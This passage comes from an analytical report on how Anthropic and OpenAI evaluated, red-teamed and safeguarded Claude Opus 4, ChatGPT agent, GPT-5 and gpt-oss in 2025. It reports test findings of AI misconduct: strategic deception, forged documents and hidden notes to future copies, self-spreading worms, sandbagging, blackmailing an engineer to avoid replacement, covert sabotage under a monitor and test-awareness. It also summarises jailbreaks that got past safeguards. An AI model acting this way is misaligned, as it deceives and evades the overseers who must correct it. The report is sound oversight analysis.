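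Anthropic expected an attacker without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question in a field. Its main defence was a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that read users' prompts and the model's answers as they appear and can block them. Slower and more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic also pays people up to $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak, and can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days.

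In a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours. This is good evidence that the method makes attacks much harder, but weaker evidence about Opus 4's safeguards, because the challenge concerned chemical weapons and Opus 4's classifiers at first covered only biological ones. Anthropic also made the new classifiers smaller and aimed for them to wrongly block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to beat. Anthropic pointed out most of these limits, and had staff and outside partners test the new system before launch.

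ASL-3 also covers security, because a thief who copied the model's weights could run it without any classifiers. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are very large, so the limit gives the company more time to notice a theft. Employees must also get a second person's approval each time they need access to the weights.

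### The rule change of 14 May

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded every insider working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders".

Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" covers anyone, whatever their skill, who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 security still had to stop employees without such access from stealing a model, but it no longer had to stop these insiders, who were best placed to do so.

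Anthropic called this a minor revision. In the policy's changelog, it argued that CBRN-3 is mainly about many people getting access to an unprotected model, and that this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model. For its threshold on automated AI research, it argued that the danger generally comes from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft.

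The argument about biological weapons is plausible, because anyone can copy a jailbreak from a website, while a thief may well keep a valuable model secret. But a stolen model could also spread, and Anthropic did not publish how many of its employees could request access. Since the company's business is training models, they may be a sizeable share of its technical staff.

The argument about AI research is less convincing, because Anthropic's own policy requires ASL-3 security for a model that can do the work of a junior researcher. That requirement makes little sense unless theft of such a model matters, perhaps because a less careful developer could use it to speed up its own research. In that case, theft by insiders matters too. This problem did not affect the release of Opus 4, which Anthropic considered well below that threshold.

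Anthropic relaxed a security standard just before it first had to meet that standard, which invites the suspicion that it could not have met the old version. Anthropic published nothing that would settle this, so outsiders can't tell whether the change affected the release. The change lowered the level of protection Anthropic had to demonstrate, but its actual security may not have become any weaker, since the second approval makes theft harder both for insiders and for hackers who take over an employee's account.

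Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the launch, concerned a different promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having fully done so. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that Anthropic had a rigorous process for changing its commitments, including board approval. The company later added that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was approaching those thresholds.

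Anthropic had dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the launch. It explained in the changelog that thresholds for different dangers do not fall neatly into numbered levels, and it promised to review all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The reason is sensible, and Anthropic disclosed the change, though only in a document linked from its main page on policy updates. But Obsolete was right that Anthropic had given up a specific commitment shortly before it would have had to keep it. Anthropic also had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards, so if the tests had shown that Opus 4 needed them, the company would have had no published standard to meet.

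### Apollo's advice against deployment

Anthropic also hired Apollo to look for deception and sabotage that its own staff might have missed. Apollo tested an early checkpoint with methods like those it had used on o1, and found that the model used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. The model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms, all to undermine its developers' intentions. It sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo questioned it. It could also deliberately underperform if it learned that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it.

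Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. The model was worse at sabotaging other AI systems than two earlier Claude models, and Apollo judged that it was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often when deception was useful, according to Anthropic's published summary.

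These two judgments are compatible, because a model that schemes incompetently can still mislead customers or damage their work, and inside an AI company it may have access to important code. Apollo had also thought a catastrophe unlikely with o1 and o3, but this model schemed more often. Although Apollo was working under contract to Anthropic and so had a financial reason to be gentle, it gave a critical assessment.

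Anthropic responded that it had already seen most of these problems. It attributed them largely, "but not entirely", to the early model following harmful instructions too readily when they appeared in the system prompt, where a company using the model sets its task. If the system prompt called for it, early versions would try to buy stolen identities and fentanyl on simulated black markets, look for weapons-grade nuclear material or help plan terrorist attacks. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal whatever the consequences, so a model that followed such instructions too readily would do badly on them.

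Anthropic then discovered it had accidentally left out the only training dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data and made several other changes to the training. It thought Apollo's scenarios were somewhat artificial, with company names such as "SocialMedia Co.", but still called the increase over Claude 3.7 Sonnet "highly concerning".

### Whether the final model was safer

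Apollo did not test the version that Anthropic released, so its advice was not a judgment of that version. Anthropic had found a specific fault in early versions and at least partly fixed it. When Anthropic asked early versions to help sell sham medical products through a health app, they almost always agreed, while the final model agreed about as rarely as previous Claude models.

Anthropic's evidence on scheming is less direct, because it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied mainly on an automated audit, in which one Claude model played a user and tried to provoke bad behaviour from the model under test. Staff wrote 207 instructions for the auditor, some inspired by scenarios like Apollo's, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the resulting 414 conversations. Anthropic concluded from this and other tests that Opus 4 now behaved roughly like its other public models in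 such scenarios.

The audit covered far more situations than a person could test by hand, and Anthropic's staff spent at least 20 hours reading conversations. But Anthropic designed the audit, and its models acted as both auditor and judge, so they could share a blind spot with the model under test. The company had also used a few prompts from the audit to train Opus 4. It doubted that this had much effect on the results and added new instructions as a precaution, but an independent test would have avoided the problem.

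Some of Anthropic's other findings on the final model were worrying. If the model believed it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, it would generally carry on, and Anthropic had added training against this so late that the behaviour was "still largely present". In another test, the model worked at a fictional company and read emails revealing that an engineer who was about to replace it with a new system was having an affair. It could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. It chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails suggested that the new system shared its values, and it did so more often than earlier models. Anthropic stressed that such behaviour was hard to provoke and that the model nearly always acted openly. Still, these results fit poorly with the claim that Opus 4 behaved much like its predecessors.

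Anthropic and Apollo had much less reason to disagree about the worst outcomes. Anthropic told Opus 4 to secretly complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one while another model watched for suspicious behaviour. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4 never succeeded, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 12% of the time. When its reasoning was hidden, Opus 4 succeeded 19% of the time, still less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These results support Apollo's view that Opus 4 was not competent enough to cause a catastrophe.

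Anthropic therefore had good reason to think that the released model was safer than the one Apollo had tested, and that neither could do catastrophic harm through scheming, but it did not have good evidence that Apollo would have changed its advice. Asking Apollo to repeat its tests on the final version was the obvious way to find out, and Anthropic did not explain why it had not done so. Repeating even a few tests would have been worthwhile, because Anthropic accepted that excessive obedience did not explain all of Apollo's findings.

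It is hard to tell how much Apollo's advice affected Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic did not release the checkpoint that Apollo had warned about, but it had noticed the main fault independently and might have fixed it anyway. Anthropic did not disclose how long Apollo had to test the checkpoint, or whether staff stopped using it internally.

Anthropic's policy did not require it to answer Apollo, because version 2.2 had no threshold for deception. The policy required a formal argument about misaligned goals only for a model that could fully replace a junior researcher, and none of the four Anthropic researchers surveyed thought Opus 4 could. Anthropic still published the advice and its reply, which gave readers a clearer view of a disagreement than OpenAI did with o3 or Google later did with Gemini 3 Pro. Outside scrutiny of Opus 4 continued after the launch, when METR reviewed Anthropic's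 case that the model posed little risk of sabotage.

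## ChatGPT agent and GPT-5: treating a model as high-risk without proof

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August. ChatGPT agent, a model related to o3, can browse websites, run code and work with a user's email and files. GPT-5 combines a fast model with a slower reasoning model. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, which it had not done with any earlier release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) say the company had no "definitive evidence" that either could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It called its decision precautionary, as Anthropic had with Opus 4 in May.

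SAG recommended this treatment both times. OpenAI's framework doesn't give the group an option to treat a model as High while leaving open whether it is, though staff must start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. Anthropic had a rule requiring stronger safeguards in such a case when it released Opus 4. OpenAI had no such rule, so its caution was voluntary, and it could decide the next borderline case differently.

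### Scores close to o3's

OpenAI had rated o3 below High in April, and neither new model was far ahead of it in biology. ChatGPT agent scored best on the questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but still fell below the median scientist's 42%. It did no better than earlier models on virology. GPT-5's reasoning model did slightly worse than o3 on unwritten laboratory know-how. It beat o3 by one percentage point on a new test based on 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories.

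In April, one version of o3 had beaten the median scientist on the protocol questions, scoring 43%. OpenAI later corrected that score to below 42% after doing more to exclude answers the model could have looked up. So part of the evidence that o3 was close to the threshold had weakened by the time OpenAI decided to be more cautious.

The best evidence of a real advance came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Eight of its staff used a version of ChatGPT agent that almost never refuses requests. They found it about as good as o3 at most tasks but better at finding and combining many sources, and thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison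 favours the agent.

SecureBio may have underrated the agent in another part of its work. The product apparently changed during testing and began to answer after a single short step of reasoning, often about 15 seconds, instead of a long series of searches. Its scores then dropped below o3's on the questions SecureBio was using. Outside testers run this risk when they evaluate an unfinished product. OpenAI did not report that SecureBio repeated the affected tests.

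OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the unrestricted agent. They rated its information as close to an expert's but found it less reliable at carrying out tasks. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Less experienced people would still need practical skills and judgment, and some of the agent's mistakes could have set even a semi-experienced person back by months. This is mixed evidence for a High rating, because OpenAI's threshold concerns people with only basic technical training.

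SecureBio found even less change with GPT-5. It judged the unrestricted reasoning model broadly similar to the unrestricted o3, slightly better on some tests and slightly worse on others.

### Why SAG recommended High

OpenAI argued that several recent improvements could together carry a model over the High threshold, even if each might look minor by itself. Its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and ChatGPT agent was a little better. This is a good argument, because a company that only compares each model with the previous one may never find a step large enough to justify new safeguards.

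OpenAI gave a more practical reason for GPT-5. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp", and that it was treating GPT-5 as High mainly to prepare the organisation for later, more capable updates. OpenAI published these reasons as its own and did not publish SAG's recommendation, so readers cannot tell whether the group's members disagreed or what else they considered.

If a model about as capable as o3 deserved High safeguards in August, o3 probably deserved them too, but OpenAI did not explain in either card why it had not changed o3's rating. A likely reason is that OpenAI was better prepared by the summer. It had worked on biological safeguards for more than a year, and the UK AI Security Institute had been testing them since May. SAG could therefore recommend High without delaying a launch while the company built the safeguards.

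An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) defended the decision. The researcher could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to do severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. Anthropic had given the same reason for its caution with Opus 4.

### The safeguards and OpenAI's case for them

OpenAI now needed a Safeguards Report and a finding from SAG that the remaining risk was low enough. It trained both models to refuse any help with weapons and to give only general answers on sensitive biology. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checks them and can block an answer. OpenAI also scans conversations for misuse, bans offenders and may report extreme cases to the police. It pays selected researchers who find universal jailbreaks and has a team to fix those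 jailbreaks.

On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous ones, but about a third of the examples it flagged were harmless. OpenAI used the same monitors for GPT-5 and did not repeat these tests. The monitors run on OpenAI's own systems, so they could not cover the open-weight models it released that month for anyone to download.

GPT-5 was the first High model that OpenAI sold to developers, who build their own products on it. This made misuse harder to trace, because when a dangerous request comes from such a product, OpenAI may not know whether the developer or one of the developer's customers is responsible. OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each user, and it could cut off developers who refused to adopt the identifier after repeated harmful requests.

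SAG found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for both releases. The public summary of the case depends on the assumption that an attacker would need to question a model persistently for weeks or months. OpenAI expected a universal jailbreak to be hard to find, and thought it would probably ban anyone who kept trying. It accepted that someone might still find one after launch, but expected to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks and fix them.

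OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped novices. It recruited people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology and gave them two one-hour quizzes about making abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. They could use the agent for one quiz but couldn't use any language model for the other.

| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
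| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI tested whether the benefit was larger than 0.6 standard deviations, which it had defined as a large effect, and obtained p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. In a one-sided test like this, p-values so close to 1 are evidence that the benefit was below that threshold, so a large benefit was unlikely, though a small one remained possible.

The study provides little evidence about the threat that most worried OpenAI, because someone with an hour to answer a quiz cannot do what an attacker could do over several months. Yet OpenAI cited the novice result as evidence that users could not extract dangerous information bit by bit, and cited it again for GPT-5 without reporting a new study. The participants also used a version of the product with safeguards, so their scores could not show whether the underlying model was High.

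OpenAI's framework also requires strong security for High models. *ChatGPT Agent*, a July 2025 blog post by the critic behind the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, complained that OpenAI had not stated whether it met its own High security standard. The post added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

The same critic objected that OpenAI had said nothing about misalignment, the risk that the model works against its developers. Now that OpenAI was treating GPT-5 as High, OpenAI's safeguards had to withstand sabotage by the model, so Apollo's tests mattered more than they had for o3. Apollo found that GPT-5's reasoning model acted deceptively in about 4% of runs designed to elicit deception, compared with 8% for o3. But GPT-5 often reasoned about the purpose of a test, so Apollo could not easily tell whether it was honest or trying to pass.

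OpenAI published Apollo's results but did not connect them to its case for the biological safeguards, which covered only malicious users and thieves. This omission is less worrying because deception dropped and the monitors are separate models. Still, OpenAI should have argued, at least briefly, that GPT-5 would not weaken the safeguards around it.

### Weaknesses that outsiders found

More than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours looking for various kinds of harmful behaviour in GPT-5. The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran the most important tests of the biological safeguards.

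| Tester and product | Time | Weaknesses found | Position at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, ChatGPT agent | Four rounds, beginning in May | 7 universal jailbreaks | OpenAI had fixed all 7 and promised to share the updated system for further tests |
| FAR.AI, ChatGPT agent | 40 hours over two weeks | 3 that beat some layers of defence | OpenAI reported no specific fixes |
| UK institute, GPT-5 | Continued until the August release | Several that beat the model's refusals, including 1 that beat every layer | OpenAI was still fixing the complete bypass |
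| FAR.AI, GPT-5 | 80 hours over one week | Several partial ones, and 1 possible complete bypass that made the answers much worse | OpenAI was fixing some and planned more work after launch |

Other testers found many minor weaknesses but few serious ones. Sixteen biologists made 179 submissions about ChatGPT agent, and 16 of them exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before the launch, OpenAI either fixed the problem behind each or decided that the content was acceptable. Nineteen biologists later spent about 380 hours on GPT-5 and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Only three produced information that OpenAI considered useful for developing a weapon, and the company concluded that its monitor would have blocked all three.

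The UK institute did better than FAR.AI partly because it had much deeper access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the institute unrestricted models, prototype safeguards, internal policy documents and the monitors' written reasoning. OpenAI also switched off account bans and sometimes particular safeguards, so testers could examine one layer at a time. FAR.AI tested GPT-5 through the developer interface and found no complete bypass that preserved answer quality, while the institute found one.

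OpenAI stresses that a real attacker would lack these advantages. That would slow the search for the same weakness, but an attacker might have more time than the institute or share discoveries with others. Testing with inside knowledge is valuable because it reveals faults before outsiders find them.

The institute and OpenAI met roughly once a week from May until the August launch. The institute attacked the prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tried again. It sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement and the training of its classifiers. The first rounds used o3 and older safeguards, but OpenAI later found that all seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent.

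The institute retested the safeguards as OpenAI improved them, but OpenAI did not report a separate retest for each fix. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent before the promised further testing of the version with all seven fixes had taken place. In its September account, OpenAI did not say whether it had finished fixing the complete bypass in GPT-5, or whether the institute had checked the fix.

According to OpenAI, the institute thought the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, the institute could still find universal attacks, but they took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings during development. The critic in *ChatGPT Agent* rightly points out that once a company has fixed the known weaknesses, outsiders still don't know how hard it is to find new ones. The institute later partly answered this for GPT-5, when it found a new weakness even after months of repairs.

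OpenAI released GPT-5 knowing of an attack that beat every layer of its safeguards. The company had claimed in its case for the safeguards that users could not cause severe harm in the ways it had considered. Given the attack, that claim depended on catching attackers before they succeeded. OpenAI argued that anyone developing the attack would have triggered numerous warnings and eventually a ban. It had some evidence for this. When it put two days of testers' activity on ChatGPT agent through its enforcement process, staff reviewed and banned all the active accounts. But an attacker who received the finished method from someone else might trigger far fewer warnings. SAG may have had a good answer to this in the internal report, but OpenAI did not publish one.

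The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found another kind of weakness in ChatGPT agent. Although CAISI had early access, it found the problem after the release, while testing the public product. Two security flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of the report, but did not mention a retest. Outside testing clearly succeeded here, though users had already been exposed to the flaws.

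### METR and the assurance checklist

METR examined whether GPT-5's reasoning model could become dangerous by acting on its own or by speeding up AI research. It had three weeks, compared with 15 days for o3. More importantly, it could read the model's reasoning for some tests. After testing o3, METR had thought this access necessary for detecting sandbagging reliably. OpenAI also supplied all the key background information METR had requested.

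METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to seriously mislead them about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to survive and spread by itself outside human control. METR also thought these conclusions would probably hold for a better model, as long as the improvement was no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

GPT-5's measured abilities were well short of what METR thought such dangers would require. Its time horizon was about two and a quarter hours, up from an hour and a half for o3. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 65 minutes to four and a half hours, but the result fitted the long-term trend. On at least seven tasks, the model never succeeded and METR was confident that the failures were genuine.

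METR had o4-mini review the reasoning from 789 runs for sandbagging, and it found no clear evidence. Staff who read some of the reasoning themselves saw that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach, and that it once correctly identified the exact test. METR believed that a sufficiently capable model could exploit this recognition to manipulate the results, but that current models were probably far from able to do so consistently without being detected.

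This judgment depended partly on facts that only OpenAI knew. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 in a way that taught it to hide bad intentions, innocent-looking reasoning would have been poor evidence of honesty. If OpenAI had a much better method than METR for drawing out the model's abilities, METR's scores could have been far too low. METR therefore sent OpenAI a list of questions, which METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist".

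OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said it knew of no methods that would drastically improve the results and no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main findings. It also said it had no particular reason to expect the model's reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR assumed. These answers and the other background information made METR much more confident than it had been in its earlier pre-release evaluations.

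The finding on sandbagging relied most heavily on OpenAI's assurances. The conclusion that GPT-5 could not survive on its own would probably hold even if one of OpenAI's answers were somewhat wrong, because METR thought the model was far from having the necessary skills. OpenAI reported no independent check of its answers. In a November report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said it had assumed similar assurances were true without verifying them.

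OpenAI also had some control over what METR could publish. Lucas Sato of METR said in a forum comment that METR had redacted details of the checklist, some longer extracts from GPT-5's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

METR described the terms of such a review more fully in November. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI still required approval of the text when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol the following June.

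METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. But it still depended on OpenAI's goodwill for confidential information. METR knew more about GPT-5 than about o3, so it could be more certain of its judgment, but that judgment was less independent, and readers had to trust both METR and OpenAI.

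### Findings that could have changed the rating

The UK institute and FAR.AI found faults in the safeguards, and OpenAI could repair them or delay a launch. Those faults did not affect whether a model was rated High, because a jailbreak shows how easily someone can reach a model's knowledge, not whether that knowledge is dangerous enough for that rating. The outside work on safeguards therefore led to many repairs but did not test OpenAI's capability determinations.

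SecureBio's findings on ChatGPT agent supported the move to a High biological rating, while its findings on GPT-5 gave SAG little reason to rate that model above o3. Since SAG had already chosen High, only evidence of Critical capability could have raised the rating. OpenAI had asked experts from Signature Science to test whether ChatGPT agent could help with new biological threats, and they rated none of their conversations with it Critical. The government institutes also tested GPT-5's biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, but OpenAI did not publish the results.

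OpenAI rated GPT-5 below High in cybersecurity, so an outside finding could more easily have contradicted it there. Pattern Labs found that the reasoning model solved 8 of 14 medium challenges and none of the four hard ones, and concluded that it met neither of OpenAI's two descriptions of High capability. Its conclusion agreed with SAG's. But OpenAI's own tests had shown that a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was noticeably better at simulated attacks, and Pattern Labs' published results did not cover that version.

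METR's reassurance about AI research had limited relevance to OpenAI's rating, because a model could be as useful as the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's High threshold without making researchers anywhere near ten times faster. METR could therefore be right about GPT-5 even if OpenAI had rated it too low. OpenAI relied on its own tests for the rating, including one in which the model diagnosed only 2% of difficult problems from the company's past research.

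METR sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, six days before the launch. A serious warning could still have delayed the public release. But METR pointed out that the best time to act would have been before it received the model, because the dangers it was studying could arise from internal use or theft of the weights. It repeated its call for earlier testing and asked that the tests leave enough margin to cover the next improvements.

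## gpt-oss: outside advice on an open-weight release

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone can download the weights and run the models without OpenAI's involvement. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model runs on a single graphics chip with 80 GB of memory.

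With an open-weight release, a company has to get its risk judgment right the first time. When the UK AI Security Institute found ways around GPT-5's safeguards, OpenAI could work on repairs and ban people who used them. It can't do either when a model runs on other people's machines. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests or to get better at something harmful. OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in gpt-oss after the launch, but it could not use their findings to fix copies already downloaded.

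OpenAI had planned to release gpt-oss in mid-July. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests, writing that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", as Gizmodo reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes a similar remark from Aidan Clark, who led research at the company: "This one can't be deprecated." The delay lasted about three weeks.

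Whether gpt-oss reached the High capability threshold also mattered more than usual. OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent as a High model by relying on monitors and bans, which it cannot impose on a downloaded model. Even a precautionary High rating would have made gpt-oss very hard to release, so OpenAI had a strong incentive to rate it below High.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Developers of open models have often estimated the danger by checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue that this does not show what a determined attacker could do. They instead made the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b they could and kept them private. They tested these versions to learn how they compared with existing models and how much more ability an attacker could draw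 out after the release.

The study covered biology and cybersecurity. The researchers left out AI self-improvement because gpt-oss was far below High in that area and they doubted that modest retraining would change this. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

| Test | Comparison | Worst-case gpt-oss-120b |
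|---|---|---|
| Faulty published laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%; higher expert mark 54% | Below both |
| Faulty unpublished laboratory protocols | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% | Below |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Between the two |
| Virology problems | Average human score 40% | Above |
| Long questions on the stages of a biological attack | Approximate expert score 20% | Above |
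| Professional-level hacking challenges | o3 | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Five simulated networks | o3, which solved none unaided | Solved none unaided |

The evidence on cybersecurity is fairly strong. Extra training barely improved the model's hacking, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Repeated attempts would help an attacker, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

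In biology, the model did well on tests of knowledge and worse on tests of diagnosing failed experiments. The worst-case version was generally a little weaker than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April. SecureBio, which had also tested ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, ran four sets of questions, and the model's average score was about the same as o3's. But in its wider assessment, summarised in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), SecureBio found the model less reliable and thorough than o3.

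SAG reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this retraining. OpenAI said the findings informed its decision to release the models, but did not publish SAG's reasoning.

o3 was an awkward yardstick by then. Two days later OpenAI treated GPT-5, which was about as capable as o3 in biology, as High, mainly to prepare for later updates. OpenAI would not be updating the downloaded copies of gpt-oss, but other people can keep improving them as techniques advance, and OpenAI cannot add safeguards when they do. If being close to o3 justified caution with a model OpenAI could still control, it is hard to see why it justified less caution with one it could not.

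OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download. Its researchers compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored close to gpt-oss. OpenAI did not retrain these models to be dangerous, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens the company's argument.

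Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still assessing gpt-oss. They made gpt-oss look less exceptional but did not make it less dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach High or Critical without any single large step. Developers therefore also need to judge a model's absolute risk, and OpenAI relied on the High threshold to do this.

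The company had also tried to limit the model's knowledge by filtering hazardous biology out of its training data and cutting some other biology data by about half, but this had no substantial effect on the biology scores. When the researchers removed the refusals from o4-mini, which was trained without the same cut in biology data, it performed about as well as gpt-oss.

### What the reviewers could see

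OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied whether AI agents can exploit real software flaws. SecureBio was also involved in the study itself, supplying tests and running some of them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company did not ask outsiders to run the whole study. Few organisations besides the major AI companies have the equipment and skills for such large experiments, so OpenAI thought outsiders would be more useful as critics of its own work. This division of labour is reasonable, but it left OpenAI to produce nearly all the evidence.

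The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and tasks, and test transcripts. They could also question the researchers for an hour. The early results and transcripts came from a modified o4-mini, because OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b later, using the reviewers' advice. The timing was a strength because the reviewers could still change how OpenAI did its tests. After testing o3 and GPT-5, METR had complained that outsiders arrived too late.

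Because the review took place early, the reviewers were commenting on a trial run with another model. In its account of the review, METR (2025) wrote that it had not attempted an overall assessment of gpt-oss or considered whether OpenAI should release the weights.

OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. A suggestion had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the tests or the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and be feasible within 14 working days using data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered safeguards. The deadline made sense for a company preparing a launch, but it excluded slow studies such as a laboratory trial with novices. OpenAI's biological threshold is about what novices can do, which none of the tests in the study measured directly.

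### Eleven adopted, eleven declined

OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and said it had acted on half of them. METR later published a tally covering only its own suggestions.

| | Recommendations | Adopted | Urgent | Urgent and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, as counted by OpenAI | 22 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| METR, by its own count | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5, plus 1 in part |

The two rows cannot come from the same list, because the other two reviewers would then have made six urgent recommendations but only five in total. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions.

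Several of the recommendations OpenAI adopted changed the evidence. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, the test with faulty published protocols. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. It also added the test with unpublished protocols, whose answers a model could not look up online. Other changes made the study easier to interpret. For instance, OpenAI began to separate questions a model refused from questions it could not answer, since retraining can remove a refusal more easily than it can supply missing knowledge.

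OpenAI gave public reasons for declining three recommendations, all marked urgent:

| Advice | OpenAI's reason for declining it |
|---|---|
| In every test, let the model produce several attempts and keep the best | It had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain |
| Stop using ProtocolQA in deciding whether a model is High | The test has limits, but it measures something the others miss |
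| Measure how much an open model adds by answering what closed models refuse | Closed models rarely refuse the mostly harmless test questions, so the result would say little about real attacks |

OpenAI did not publish the other eight recommendations it declined or its reasons for rejecting them. METR confirms that OpenAI explained its refusals to METR.

The first of the three probably would not have changed the conclusion. In cybersecurity, the additional methods OpenAI tried raised scores by at most four percentage points. In biology, OpenAI had the model answer the know-how questions many times and took the most common answer, which did not help. The remaining doubt is about ProtocolQA, because OpenAI reported no similar experiment on it and the model's low score there was important to the case for release.

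The third piece of advice concerned an attacker who uses a closed model for most of the work and turns to gpt-oss only when the closed model refuses. This advice could have changed OpenAI's estimate of how much the release added to existing risk, but probably not its finding on the High threshold. OpenAI was right that its tests could not measure the risk from such an attacker well. That limitation also weakens its claim that the release added little risk, because a model no better than its closed rivals can still be useful to an attacker if it never refuses.

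Dropping ProtocolQA could have mattered most. METR noted that o3 had beaten experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Without it, OpenAI would have had much less reason to say that models like o3 were below High. OpenAI said that removing the test would leave a major gap. But keeping it is not necessarily the cautious choice, because if a model must do well on ProtocolQA before OpenAI calls it High, the test makes that rating harder to reach.

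The new test of unpublished protocols reduces this problem, since gpt-oss and o3 both scored below the expert mark on that test too. So OpenAI might well have reached the same conclusion without ProtocolQA, but only because it had followed other advice and added this similar test.

### The thresholds METR could not see

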